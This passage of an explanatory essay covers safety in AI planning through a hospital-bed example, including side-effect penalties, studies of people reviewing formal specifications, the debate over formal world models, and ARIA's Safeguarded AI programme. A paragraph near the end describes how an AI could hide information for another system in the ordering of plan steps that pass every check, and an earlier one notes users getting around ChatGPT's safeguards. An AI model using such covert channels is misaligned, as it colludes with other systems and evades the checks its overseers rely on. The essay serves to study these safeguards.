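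The choice between rules and costs matters most when harm is unavoidable. Without bed C, every valid plan for Ann discharges Ben. Under the constraint, the task has no solution and the staff must decide what to do, whereas with costs alone the planner returns a plan that incurs the penalty and sends Ben home. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) gives the example of a car that has to drive through puddles because every road to its destination has them. A cost is reasonable for puddles, but getting no plan is safer when the alternative is sending a sick patient home.

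### Penalties for side effects

All these remedies require someone to foresee that a plan might discharge Ben. Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues looked for more general protection in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (2022). They define a side effect as any change to the state that is not explicitly part of the goal. The simplest way to limit side effects is to choose a plan that leaves the fewest facts outside the goal changed from the initial state.

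For Ann's new task, this measure gives the following results. Each plan ends up with bed A clean, as it was at the start.

| Plan | Actions | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Discharge Ben, clean B, transfer Ann, clean A | 4 | 3 |
| Clean C, move Ben to C, clean B, transfer Ann, clean A | 5 | 6 |
| The same, then move Ben from C to A | 6 | 3 |

The discharge plan has three side effects: Ann is no longer in bed A, bed A is free, and Ben is no longer in bed B. Moving Ben to bed C instead has the same three and adds three more: he is in bed C, and bed C is now clean and occupied. Counting changes therefore ranks the plan the staff want below the one that sends Ben home sick. Klassen and colleagues note that counting doesn't distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. Someone could weight each fact, but would have to do so for every domain.

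Their main proposal is to judge a plan by what others can still achieve afterwards. A plan has a *goal side effect* if another agent could have reached a certain goal before the plan but cannot reach it afterwards. The user lists possible future goals, each with an agent *i*, a goal *g* and a weight *w*. The score of a plan is then

the sum of *w*(*g*, *i*) over all listed pairs for which *i* can no longer reach *g*

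and the planner looks for a plan with the lowest score. Suppose the list contains one goal with weight 1, that the night staff may want Ben in bed C. After a discharge they cannot achieve this, because no action readmits him. After either of the other plans they can, so the discharge scores 1 and the others 0. If the weights are the probabilities that each goal comes next, the lowest score gives the next agent the best chance of being able to reach its goal.

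A stricter measure also counts *policy side effects*, where a plan stops a particular way of reaching a goal from working. If the night staff intended to clean bed C and transfer Ben there from bed B, they could not do so as intended after the third plan in the table, which leaves Ben in bed A. They could still get him to bed C, but they would need a new plan.

Klassen and colleagues add bookkeeping actions to the task so that an ordinary planner can minimise these scores. To protect future goals, the planner saves a copy of the state after reaching the real goal. It then tries each listed goal from that saved state, and adds a goal's weight to the plan's total if it gives up on that goal. The solution with the lowest total begins with a plan that leaves the most valuable set of goals reachable.

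Klassen and colleagues tested the method on ten tasks with 27 listed goals in total. Ordinary planning made six of the goals unreachable, minimising changed facts made four unreachable, and protecting the listed goals made one unreachable. In one floor-painting task, minimising changed facts blocked a goal that the ordinary plan had left open. Ordinary planning took about half a second per task, while planning with protected goals took between 14 and 97 seconds. They caution that the number of side effects depends heavily on the domain.

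*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) had already proposed rewarding an agent for preserving the ability to perform future tasks. Klassen and colleagues also consider other agents, because a tall robot might put an object on a shelf that it can reach but shorter agents can't.

The method has several limits:

- If nobody lists a goal that involves Ben, discharging him scores 0. A longer list gives more protection but takes longer to plan for.
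- The score covers only goals that somebody pursues straight after the plan. It ignores longer sequences of goals and agents that act at the same time.
- If the domain file has an `admit` action, Ben's discharge counts as reversible and has no goal side effect, however much harm he suffers at home.
- The domain file must have words for the harm. A planner cannot avoid breaking a vase if no fact records whether the vase is broken.

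*An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* argues that incomplete goals may become an important problem for future planning systems. Hand-written domain files usually describe only what a few tasks require. Models learned from data could describe much more of the world. This would give planners more ways to cause side effects, but it would also let programs detect more of these effects.

The ward can use this work without changing its planner. A short program can compare the first and last states and show the nurse the message "Ben was in bed B and is now in no bed." She can then object to the discharge even if she didn't foresee it. To catch a temporary discharge, the program must also compare the states in between.

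### Who can review the specification

Researchers seldom test the common claim that formal specifications are easy for people to understand. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, examined 25 papers that made this claim about temporal logic and found that none had tested it on people. They then ran an experiment with 62 participants, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods.

The participants saw a game of capture the flag on a grid and a set of constraints on the blue team's movements. They had to decide whether every plan that met the constraints would win, some would lose, or no plan could meet them. An overseer checking a planning goal faces a similar question. On average, participants answered 45 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 33 per cent expected from random guessing. Translating the symbols into English or drawing them as a decision tree made no significant difference.

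The participants tended to accept specifications. When the constraints allowed the blue team to lose, participants gave the wrong answer more often than the right one. They were almost as confident when wrong as when right. Familiarity with formal methods improved accuracy somewhat, but participants who had it tended to be particularly overconfident. An overseer should therefore not treat a reviewer's confident approval as strong evidence that a specification is safe.

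These constraints included times and distances, so they were harder to read than `(in ann bed-b)` and are a better guide to how people would cope with PDDL3 constraints. Training can help with simpler questions. In an earlier study that Siu and colleagues review, students taking a course on specification correctly interpreted symbols in the formal language Z 89 per cent of the time, logical implications 79 per cent and incomplete operations 63 per cent.

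Studies of people reading PDDL itself are rare, and the clearest one is small. *Planning in the Wild* (Strobel and Kirsch, 2015) gave eight beginners a 30-minute tutorial and then six minutes to find 17 errors in a 54-line domain file. The beginners found 7.6 errors on average, or 10.3 when an editor coloured the correct syntax. A parser would find syntax errors anyway, so the experiment is weak evidence of how well people notice a missing effect or an incomplete goal. A diagram of the object types nearly halved the time people needed to answer most questions about those types, but it did not help with a question that also required reading the actions.

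*Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which language models answer users' questions about conflicts between goals. If the nurse had asked for Ben to stay in bed B, such a system could explain why Ann cannot have that bed. But it can explain a conflict only between goals that somebody has stated.

People tend to approve what they are shown, so asking reviewers for an unacceptable plan that satisfies the goal is probably better than asking them whether the goal is right. None of these studies tested this method, so the ward should first try it on goals with known omissions.

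### The dispute over formal world models

Dalrymple and colleagues want formal guarantees for AI systems far more powerful than a ward planner. They argue that testing cannot provide enough assurance. Their example is ChatGPT, which OpenAI evaluated for months before release, yet users got around its safety precautions within a day. They also compare AI today to early bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better engineering theory later cut the failure rate to below 0.4 per cent per decade.

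They accept that nobody can predict people exactly. Their proposed world models can include a set of possible behaviours, and the verifier must show that the system is safe under all of them. On the ward, the model would cover both the case where a nurse from the next corridor fills bed C and the case where the nurse leaves it free, and a plan would pass only if it worked in both.

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson doubts that such models can support strong guarantees about the physical world in the near term. When the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, its engineers had formally checked the landing software for internal errors, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed, or even that a faulty transistor would not stop the software. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes only about 20 per cent of Mars missions' failure risk to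 software.

He also argues that the most serious AI threats involve human bodies and minds, which are far too complex to simulate. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes of the life of a single, deliberately simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even a perfect model would need accurate data about the starting state, and mapping one millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes of data. A proof about a machine is also of little use unless someone can confirm that the actual machine matches the one in the proof.

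Nora Ammann, in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, replies that a model can be accurate without being exact. If it predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, a proof can rely on that limit without knowing the temperature. She argues that showing a virus cannot infect people would require modeling only whether its proteins can get it into a human cell, not the whole course of an illness. This cautious test would also reject some useful gene therapies. Ammann adds that a monitor can compare the model's predictions with what happens and switch to a safer backup system when they diverge. She suggests cryptographic checks and tamper-resistant hardware to keep the machine consistent with the proof.

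Dickson also says the proposal's supporters believe in failure rates of zero. Agustín Martinez Suñe objects that this misrepresents the proposal, because a safety specification can set a limit on the probability of harm.

The two sides are closer on practical uses than this exchange suggests. Dickson expects formal methods to keep improving the software of cars and drones. Ammann considers her approach suitable for electrical grids and supply chains, but not for chatbots or problems that depend on what particular people do. A commenter on her post raised the weakest part of the case by asking how anyone could build a cautious but reliable model of human psychology. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to write verified software, but denies that this can replace other work on AI safety.

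Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if AI systems can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This supports the claim that good predictions are possible, but not that people could read and check the model that makes them. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that a model of human behaviour may have to give up either accuracy or readability.

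For checked plans, the objections matter less in a warehouse, where a few facts determine whether an action works, than on a ward, where patients and staff act for their own reasons. A more accurate model of the hospital would not have helped Ben. Even a perfect simulation, which would predict his discharge correctly, would not stop a validator from accepting the plan unless the specification ruled out that outcome.

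Ammann also considers an AI that hides something harmful in an output that passes every check. Her remedy is to require a proof that the output is the only correct one. The AI can then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit of information. Plans rarely meet this condition. Ten bed cleanings that can take place in any order have 10! = 3,628,800 possible orders, enough to encode any four-letter word for another system that reads the schedule. A program can remove this channel by sorting the cleanings into a fixed order and validating the plan again, but the AI could still encode information in its choice of which patient to move.

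### The Safeguarded AI programme

The largest test of these ideas was to be the £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple launched at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder. The programme was originally meant to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. It was also meant to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper".

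The programme has since changed direction. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that he stopped funding specialised AI for the programme because general models were improving faster than he had expected. Ammann has succeeded him as director. In her programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), she moves the £18 million set aside for that work to tools for modelling and verification, and acknowledges that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely.

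The first applications are now in cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, eight new projects will share £22 million to test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. ARIA dropped a planned second round of projects on systems that combine software with physical processes, though the first round continues. It attributes the change to rapid AI progress, so the decision is not evidence that Dickson was right about the physical world, but there will be fewer trials that could have shown whether he was.

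Ammann's thesis still lists healthcare delivery and planning tools with guarantees relative to a formal model as possible later uses. Ammann also predicts that as AI takes over more of the proving, trust will rest mainly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to check. The programme, due to end in late 2027, is funding research on how to help people check them, including tools that look for hidden assumptions and counterexamples.
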